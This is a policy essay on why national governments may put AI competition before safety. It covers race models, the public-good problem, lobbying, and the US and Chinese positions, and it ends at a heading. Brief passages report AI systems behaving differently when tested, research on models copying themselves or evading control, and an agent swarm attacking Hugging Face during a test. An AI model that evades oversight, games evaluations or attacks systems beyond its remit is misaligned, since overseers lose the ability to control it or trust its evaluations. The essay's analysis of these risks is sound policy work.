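# Why national governments may not prioritise AI safety, and the role of academics in setting the agenda

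## What it means for a government to give AI safety priority

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. It became a regular subject for governments in 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Several governments have since set up bodies to study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. But many researchers think that states competing for wealth and military strength will neglect safety unless scientists and campaigners keep pressing them. Others think that competition should come first, or that governments act well enough on their own once a danger looks like a threat to security. Judging between these views requires some idea of what "priority" would look like in practice, and of what "safety" means, since officials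 and researchers use the word for at least two different things.

### The narrow and the wide sense of AI safety

AI safety in the narrow sense is about preventing catastrophe. One worry is large-scale misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to help make a pathogen or a gang automating its attacks on hospital computers. The other is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. The wide sense also covers harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, and breaches of privacy and other rights.

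The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field tend to define AI safety in the wide sense, as the prevention of harm from AI, but work with a narrow sense that treats research on bias or privacy as marginal. They would prefer the field to follow its own definition and judge every project by the harm it prevents. That is a reasonable view of how to run a research field, but understanding what governments do requires both senses, because governments have treated work that fits the narrow sense differently from work that fits only the wide one.

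The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the founding document of the first state body for testing advanced AI. It lists four areas for the institute's early tests: dangerous uses such as cybercrime and weapons, harms to society such as bias and discrimination, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. On 14 February 2025, a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would still cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would also cover crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

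Loss of control also remained a concern, although the press release did not mention it. Ten days later a minister warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Security Institute's research questions now include whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The institute also studies how AI could sway people's views, so part of the wide sense of safety remains under another name.

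A government can drop one sense of AI safety and keep the other partly because the work is separable. Testing whether a model helps with nerve agents does not depend on testing it for discrimination, so a minister can cut either without affecting the other. Catastrophic harms also fit the existing work of defence and interior ministries. In *Framing and the formation of global health priorities*, Shiffman and Shawar (2022) reviewed research on how health problems win attention and identified three influential framings, including "securitisation", the presentation of a problem as an existential threat.

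The wide sense is also a partisan issue, at least in the United States. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) wrote that some Republicans suspect people who talk of "AI safety" are often really promoting the social policies of the left. The White House's 2025 plan for AI recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. Kraus saw a danger for the narrow sense too, because an administration that dislikes a few of the topics may come to distrust all talk of AI risk, including talk of pathogens.

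The word "security" is also ambiguous. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" only for avoiding unintended harm where there is no attacker, but governments do not use the word so strictly, as the British institute's mixed programme shows. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese engineers and computer scientists have long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), President Xi Jinping calls on both countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI, and a translator could as easily have written "security". He also demands that AI always remain under human control, which is a matter of safety in the narrow sense in either language.

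### Four measures of priority

Political scientists who study health policy have worked on a similar problem for longer. Shiffman (2007), in *Generating Political Priority for Public Health Causes in Developing Countries*, compared how far leaders in five countries gave deaths in childbirth sustained attention and backed it with money and other resources. A study of stillbirth prevention in Uganda, *Building on momentum from the global campaigns*, takes three signs of priority from his work: leaders voice concern in public and in private, the government enacts policies, and it allocates and releases money in proportion to the problem.

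These carry over to AI fairly well, but AI needs a fourth. No state expects to gain on a rival by neglecting women in childbirth, whereas a state may well expect to gain on a rival by neglecting AI safety. That gives four things to look at:

- What a government says. The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, did not use the word "safety" once in their 2025 statement on AI, by Kraus's count.
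- What it spends. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute.
- What it makes binding. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests companies' systems under voluntary agreements, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, so those agreements oblige no company to take part.
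- What it will give up in speed or advantage. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalled.

Words are the easiest way for a government to show that AI safety is a priority, but people can interpret them in opposite ways. When the US Department of Commerce renamed the country's AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from a US advocacy group, described the change as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The department's statement partly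 supports both interpretations. The centre would continue testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the statement does not mention loss of human control, and the department also gave the centre the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Spending is a harder sign of priority to fake, but it has to be judged against some standard. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, claimed in a speech covered by Computer Weekly that Britain's £100 million was more than any other country had put into AI safety. Even if that was true, it is weak evidence of priority, because the health researchers' test is whether the sum is in proportion to the problem. People who disagree about the size of the risk from AI will also disagree about the right sum.

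In the same speech Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. His institute's founding document said that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release AI systems. Britain in late 2023 therefore did well on words and money but left companies free to decline its tests, so judging it on only one of these measures would have been misleading.

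The strongest sign that a government gives AI safety priority ought to be a sacrifice, such as slowing its own industry, but a sacrifice can be hard to recognise. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If we take him at his word, the United States conceded nothing in the race to build better systems, and the agreement is mainly words. However, an army that did keep a human in every major decision might act more slowly in a war, which would be a sacrifice.

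### Three stages at which outsiders can have influence

People outside government do not make these decisions, but they can influence them, and the timing of that influence matters a good deal. Much of this work happens at a "policy table", meaning any meeting or body with a limited list of participants where officials settle the agenda, text or follow-up of a policy.

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems decision-makers take up, rather than what they then decide. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests two ways to do this. One is to make better arguments, either to officials or to the public, whose worry will eventually reach officials. The other is to have proposals ready for when interest rises, perhaps after an AI accident. Political scientists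 call such a moment a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

A group can succeed in raising a subject without helping to write the decision that follows. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser whom Kraus quotes, said it was "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House. These were public promises that no law enforces. Much of the code's wording therefore came from the companies' promises, regardless of who had put AI risk on the G7's agenda.

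Follow-up covers who carries out a decision after it is signed, who checks that they do, and whether anyone renews it. In 2024 leading AI companies signed a pledge at the Munich Security Conference to curb AI's risks to elections, which are part of AI safety in the wide sense. The pledge lapsed at the end of the year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. Health campaigns have a similar problem with follow-up. The Uganda study found little country-level data on how far governments had carried out the recommendations of the global campaigns against stillbirth.

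A decision can also leave most of the hard questions to this stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Experts who had argued for the channel could see it announced and still not get the reporting rules or the threshold they wanted.

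### Who speaks for safety

University researchers have the clearest claim to be heard because they do not sell AI systems and other scientists can check what they publish. But they have limited access to the most advanced systems. In 2023 the UK government observed that most tests of these systems took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Academics also have their own interests in grants and standing. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the borders of a field help decide whom the public regards as an expert and who joins the political conversation, so an argument over the meaning of "AI safety" is partly an argument over who gets to take part. Academics whom governments do invite may still have a limited role. When Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI risk, it specified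 that the report would make no policy recommendations, which gave him and his co-writers much more influence over the agenda than over the policies themselves.

Civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as rights groups, charities and campaigns, can speak for people whom AI systems affect and who would otherwise have no say. These organisations do not all argue for the same things. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, warned that weaknesses in frontier AI systems used in defence could themselves threaten national security (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). Whittlestone looks for proposals that would also serve a government's other aims, such as growth or crisis planning, and insists that they must genuinely do so. Civil society groups depend on donors or members,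 and politicians who dislike their conclusions can present them as partisan. Senator Ted Cruz did so in April 2025, when he accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship.

Employees of AI companies are closest to the systems and may see a danger months before anyone else. They are also the least free to describe it, because their employer pays them, often partly in shares, and can hold them to confidentiality. Those who resign can speak more openly, but their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

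The heads of the same companies have the easiest access to policymakers. By late May 2023 the head of OpenAI had testified before the US Congress and warned of human extinction. Such a warning makes him more credible because it seems to go against his own interest, but it also advertises how powerful his product is. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes how AI executives' public language has since shifted from safety towards action and innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all presented AI as a national contest in submissions to the US government, and that Anthropic endorsed the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". It is also not always clear which harms a company means by "safety". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's publications, found that the word was rare on the company's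 website before 2019 and later came to cover many related concerns.

Government scientists, such as the staff of an AI safety institute, have no product to sell and can see information that academics cannot. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. But these scientists answer to ministers, who can quickly change their remit. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, announced the British institute's new name and focus at a security conference in Munich, and explained the name to the chair of the parliamentary science committee in a letter dated ten days later (Kyle, 2025). Civil servants who disagree with such a decision rarely say so in public.

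### From November 2023 to November 2026

Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain and the United States both launched AI safety institutes that month. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. The next two were called the "Action" summit, in Paris in February 2025, and the "Impact" summit, in Delhi in 2026. *Position* (2026) interprets this sequence as part of a wider move away from catastrophic risk. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own in June. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, whatever a system's ability,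 since an order of 29 September 2026. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

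## Why states might put competition before safety

Scott Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead, which is one reason a government might do little about a danger it knows about. Governments may also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. Most of the benefit of safety may go to other countries, voters may not notice it, and officials may not know how dangerous AI systems are because the companies that build them hold the evidence. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

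### Rivalry between states

In a race dynamic, each competitor takes less care because it expects the others to do the same. An example with invented numbers shows when two states would end up in one. Each state can develop AI fast or carefully. If both are careful, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one is careful, it gets 1 and the fast state gets 4. If both go fast, each gets 2.

Going fast can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Suppose each state expects to lose L from accidents if one state goes fast, and 1.5L if both do. The table shows the benefits minus this expected loss, first in terms of L and then for three values of L.

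| Outcome | In general | L = 0.5 | L = 1.5 | L = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful: each gets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only one fast: the fast state gets | 4 − L | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Only one fast: the careful state gets | 1 − L | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both fast: each gets | 2 − 1.5L | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1.75 |

A state that expects its rival to be careful gets 3 by being careful too and 4 − L by going fast, so it should go fast only if L is below 1. A state that expects its rival to go fast gets 1 − L by being careful and 2 − 1.5L by going fast, so it should go fast if L is below 2.

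When L is below 1, going fast is therefore best whatever the rival does, and both states end up with less than the 3 they could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When L is between 1 and 2, each state does best by copying the other, so two careful states will stay careful and two fast ones will stay fast. When L is above 2, being careful is best whatever the rival does.

Scientists who warn about AI are in effect trying to raise governments' estimates of L, while experts on monitoring help each government check what the other is doing. If L is below 1, checking achieves nothing by itself, because a government would gain by going fast even if it could see its rival being careful. Only a higher estimate of the danger, or a penalty for going fast, would change its choice. If L is between 1 and 2, checking can decide the outcome. A state should then be careful if it thinks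 the chance that its rival is careful is more than 2/L − 1. With L at 1.2, it has to be two-thirds sure of its rival, and with L at 1.5, only one-third sure. If L is above 2, it should be careful whatever it expects its rival to do.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts L at 2.5 and the other at 0.5, the more worried government will be careful while the other goes fast. Scientists would not end the race by convincing only Washington or only Beijing.

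Researchers disagree about which range the real world is in. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* give opposite answers in their titles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma case for racing and disputes it, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, that winning may be worth less, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. In the illustration, these objections would mean that L is higher than 1 and the fast state's 4 is too high.

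*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three ranges in a much more detailed model. Two firms continually choose how fast to improve their AI systems while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better system is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At medium risk, racing is stable, but so is "pacing", in which the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but in a simple version of the model even very fast safety research does not rule out racing, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

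### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race that researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

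A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team slightly cuts its safety level, s, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s equals µ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety, which is an s of 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster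 is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety.

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model. When two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes more risks when its rival is close behind. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

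That formula also supports an argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that he assumed the US government would want to spend its lead that way and that China would not attack first. Another difficulty is that the United States and China cannot both have a lead. If both try to get one, they will probably end up close together, which is the dangerous case.

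In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) focus on money rather than capability in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so the risk rises.

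When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The same reasoning would apply to a government that expected AGI to do it more harm than good but thought a rival would build it anyway.

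Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms can work on safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources increase the risk. Limiting access to computing power, which many people have proposed as a safety measure, could therefore increase the risk in a race with few competitors. The researchers also think that a firm could slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slowly itself, and that a public project designed for safety could have a similar effect.

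### What carries over from firms to states

Some researchers study states directly. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. But most detailed results are about firms or unnamed teams, and states differ from both in several ways.

The most important difference between firms and states is that firms usually have a government above them. If ten companies in one country all want to slow down, their government can make a rule that binds all ten. Rendall and colleagues point out that no authority can do this for sovereign states. Enmity may also be higher between states than between firms. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than nuclear war. That is an enmity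 above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

Other differences favour caution. Only two states are in serious contention to lead in AI, and fewer competitors generally means less danger in these models. States also have more to lose than firms. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms that lose only their profits in a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about harm to society. A government ought to care about its citizens' lives, so it ought to accept a slower pace than a company would.

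However, most states do not build frontier AI themselves. Their companies do, and those companies compete with one another at home. A government that wants to beat a foreign rival may welcome this domestic race, which involves more competitors than a race between states and adds pressure to spend on speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes both the United States and China as avoiding the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety work takes away from development. Its evidence is that leading AI companies closed safety teams. The closures show a race between companies, but not that either government wanted them.

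The size of the prize can also be a reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that would justify an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states care above all about survival, then a state that was losing the race would have a strong reason to attack its rival before it was too late. In the illustration, raising the fast state's 4 on these grounds means raising L as well. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the attack, because they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an apparently harmless research programme, although they think war becomes more likely if its rival's AI is visibly improving itself.

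### Safety as a global public good

Even a government with no rivals might do too little about AI safety, because safety is partly a global public good, whose benefits reach every country whether or not it paid for them. Suppose ten equal countries could each adopt a precaution that costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm, spread evenly over all ten. A country that adopts it spends $1 billion and avoids only $0.5 billion of harm to itself, so it has no selfish reason to do so. If all ten adopted it, each would spend $1 billion and avoid $5 billion of harm.

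Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate this problem from rivalry. In his model, three AI companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each wants the prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger its research creates. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

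Gan attributes about 65% of that difference in risk to the contest for the prize and about 35% to the shared danger. In a milder scenario, where racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for only 44%. These shares are averages, because the split depends on which problem one imagines removing first. The inputs are also guesses about the future, mostly from a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The conclusion that ending the contest would still leave some of the problem seems more robust. Companies with no interest in beating one another would still go faster than was good for all of them.

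A single careful company does not solve the problem either. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. Gan also finds that making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would only reduce the risk from 75% to 53.6% if they kept racing. A government that funds safety research but does not limit speed may therefore get less safety than it expects.

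How badly countries underprovide safety also depends on the kind of safety. A published method for keeping AI systems under control would be useful everywhere, so one generous country could supply the whole world. Restraint works only if every country exercises it, because a single country could build a system nobody can control even if all the others were careful. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome.

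Shared risk can make competitors slower. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may rush to release AI to gain the advantage of being first, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A country with no leading AI company might likewise wait and learn from accidents elsewhere, but its caution would do little to make anyone else safer.

The public-good argument is weakest for the largest countries and the worst disasters. The United States would get a large share of the benefit from preventing a worldwide catastrophe, since its own people would be among the dead. If American officials were convinced that human extinction was a serious possibility, the safety of Americans alone would justify heavy spending. When a large country neglects such a risk, its officials are more likely to doubt the danger than to want other countries to pay.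 The argument better explains why smaller countries contribute little, and why a government might fund protection for its own hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks but not research that every country could use.

### Domestic politics

A minister can open a new data centre in front of cameras and take credit for the jobs. If a safety rule prevents an accident, nobody sees the benefit, but companies will still complain about the cost. Politicians therefore have more to gain from growth than from caution, even if they care about both.

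Short terms of office make this worse when the danger is far away. A president with two years left suffers all the political damage from a strict rule, while a successor may get the benefit. But this argument depends on slow progress in AI. If officials thought a serious accident was likely before the next election, a short term would give them a reason to act quickly.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. A government that simply followed public opinion would slow AI down. One reason it may not is that the worry is spread over millions of people, most of whom will never read a draft law, while a company that a rule would hurt can send someone to argue over every clause.

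The best-known European case is France's change of position on general-purpose AI in 2023. In the first half of 2022, France chaired EU governments' meetings on the AI Act, the EU's planned AI law. It proposed that the law cover general-purpose systems, which earlier drafts had largely left out. In spring 2023, three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris, which quickly became France's main hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

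That June the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed such duties and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued for a similar approach, in which the law would regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models. Cédric O also campaigned against strict rules for models.

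Despite the three governments' objections, negotiators agreed in December on binding rules for general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful ones and some exemptions for openly released models, as Mistral's then were. President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, but France accepted the law in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some members of the European Parliament who had heard the company defended as Europe's independent alternative to large American companies.

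Mistral may have changed France's position, but the timing alone does not establish this. Germany took the same position with a smaller national company to protect, Aleph Alpha, and Italy took it without any company of similar prominence. French officials could also have wanted a European competitor for their own reasons, without any lobbying. The case is better evidence for the more modest claim that a government becomes less willing to regulate an industry once it has a promising company in it. It also shows that such a company has limited power when its government has to negotiate with 26 others and a parliament.

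### Dependence on companies for information

A government that wanted to put safety first would still need to know how dangerous AI systems are, and much of the evidence is inside the companies that build them. Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay between building a system and releasing it makes it harder for rival firms to keep to a slower pace, because one firm can build up a bigger lead before the other notices and responds. Two governments that had agreed to go slowly would face the same problem.

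This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their older model choose their safety level only once, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and can react, so each has less to gain from breaking the truce. The teams in the older model also know how dangerous a given level of safety is, which is what governments most need to find out.

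Companies have an interest in how governments answer that question and in what governments believe about foreign competitors. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from a more competitive policy. In the illustration, a government that heard mainly from such groups could set L too low and underestimate the probability that its rival would be careful, and both mistakes would make it go fast.

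However, companies do not always play down the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show why a company might sincerely want regulation, because a rule for the whole industry would let it spend more on safety without falling behind its competitors. If a government dismissed every corporate warning as advertising, it would lose some of its best information.

Governments can reduce their dependence by hiring their own experts and testing systems themselves, as Britain has done since 2023. But this requires staff, who are easy to lose. Rendall and colleagues recount that most of the US government's AI workers were among the probationary federal employees, all of whom the Trump administration set out to dismiss in early 2025. Even a well-staffed institute has trouble getting clear answers, because frontier AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.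 The companies may not know the answers to some questions either.

### The objection that talk of a race creates the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if no race was under way. It could encourage governments to cut corners on safety, discourage them from cooperating, and eventually start the race it described. In a 2025 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

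Talk of an AI race is common in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find much less sign of a race in how the two governments behave. They see nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, which would be odd if the two countries were racing.

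One reply is that competition over AI does not depend on anyone's belief in superintelligence. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, a year before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their warning. RAND, an American research organisation, describes five national contests: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market, and to manage large-scale risks. A government could ignore the contest for AGI and still compete hard to equip its soldiers and win export sales. That alone would make it reluctant to burden its companies with safety rules.

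The illustration suggests that both sides can be right, depending on how great the danger is. When L is below 1, a state gains by going fast whatever it hears about its rival, so better rhetoric would not stop it. When L is between 1 and 2, a state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A false story about a racing China could then push the United States into racing, and China would have good reason to follow. Rendall and colleagues fear this outcome, because they think China may not be racing now but could feel forced to start if the American story is widely believed.

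Talk can also affect which danger people notice. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, distinguished between a "competition frame" and a "caution frame". The first focuses on who develops powerful AI first and what they do with it, the second on the risk that somebody, possibly with good intentions, develops it carelessly and everyone suffers. Karnofsky expected people to give too much weight to competition, because beating a rival excites them more than avoiding a shared disaster. He still thought competition mattered, and officials who focus on it can reply that falling behind is itself a danger.

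### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different expectations about what governments will do, although some of them overlap.

| Explanation | What governments would do if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Avoid rules that slow their own companies, especially when the rival is close; accept limits once they fear the danger more or can check on the rival | A leading state slows its companies with no assurance about its rival |
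| Global public good | Pay for protection at home, such as defence against cyberattacks, and leave research on loss of control to others | Small countries spend heavily on research that everyone can use |
| Domestic politics | Change course after elections or visible accidents, or when a promising national company appears | The same safety policy survives a change of government and industry complaints |
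| Dependence on companies | Act on dangers that companies have disclosed, with rules close to the companies' existing practice | A government regulates a danger that companies have not acknowledged |

Rivalry and domestic politics could each explain France's conduct in 2023, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Countries with no frontier AI company are a better test, because they have no leading company to protect and little prospect of winning a race. If rivalry or lobbying is the main obstacle, these countries can be expected to be the most willing to regulate. If the main obstacle is that safety is a public good, they can be expected to do little as well, because most of the benefit of their efforts would go to other countries.

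## The case that governments are right to put competition first

Governments may know about the danger and be right to put competition first, a possibility that none of these explanations covers. The US government openly takes that view, and people outside government have added arguments for it.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the American position at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Reuters), and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). But he said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

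The reasoning became official policy that July. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called it a "national security imperative" for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so the White House evidently thought some safety work was compatible with that goal.

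In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the AI industry to slow down, a request harder to reconcile with winning. Its author, Dario Amodei, is chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could outpace people's ability to control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

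He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called this "pacing" and said it did not mean halting development.

Trump refused to back a slowdown in AI development. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his argument that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead. He also called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*. But he does not oppose every safeguard. He signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies at the end of September, and by November he was open to guardrails as long as they did not put the United States second to China.

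The Chinese response was hostile too. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but the newspaper is better evidence of the party's line than of Xi's own words.

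China had a specific reason to object to the slowdown Amodei proposed, which would have kept China behind. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wanted to deny China advanced chips and stop its companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Beijing's rejection of those terms is weak evidence about how it would respond to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

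### Setting the rules from in front

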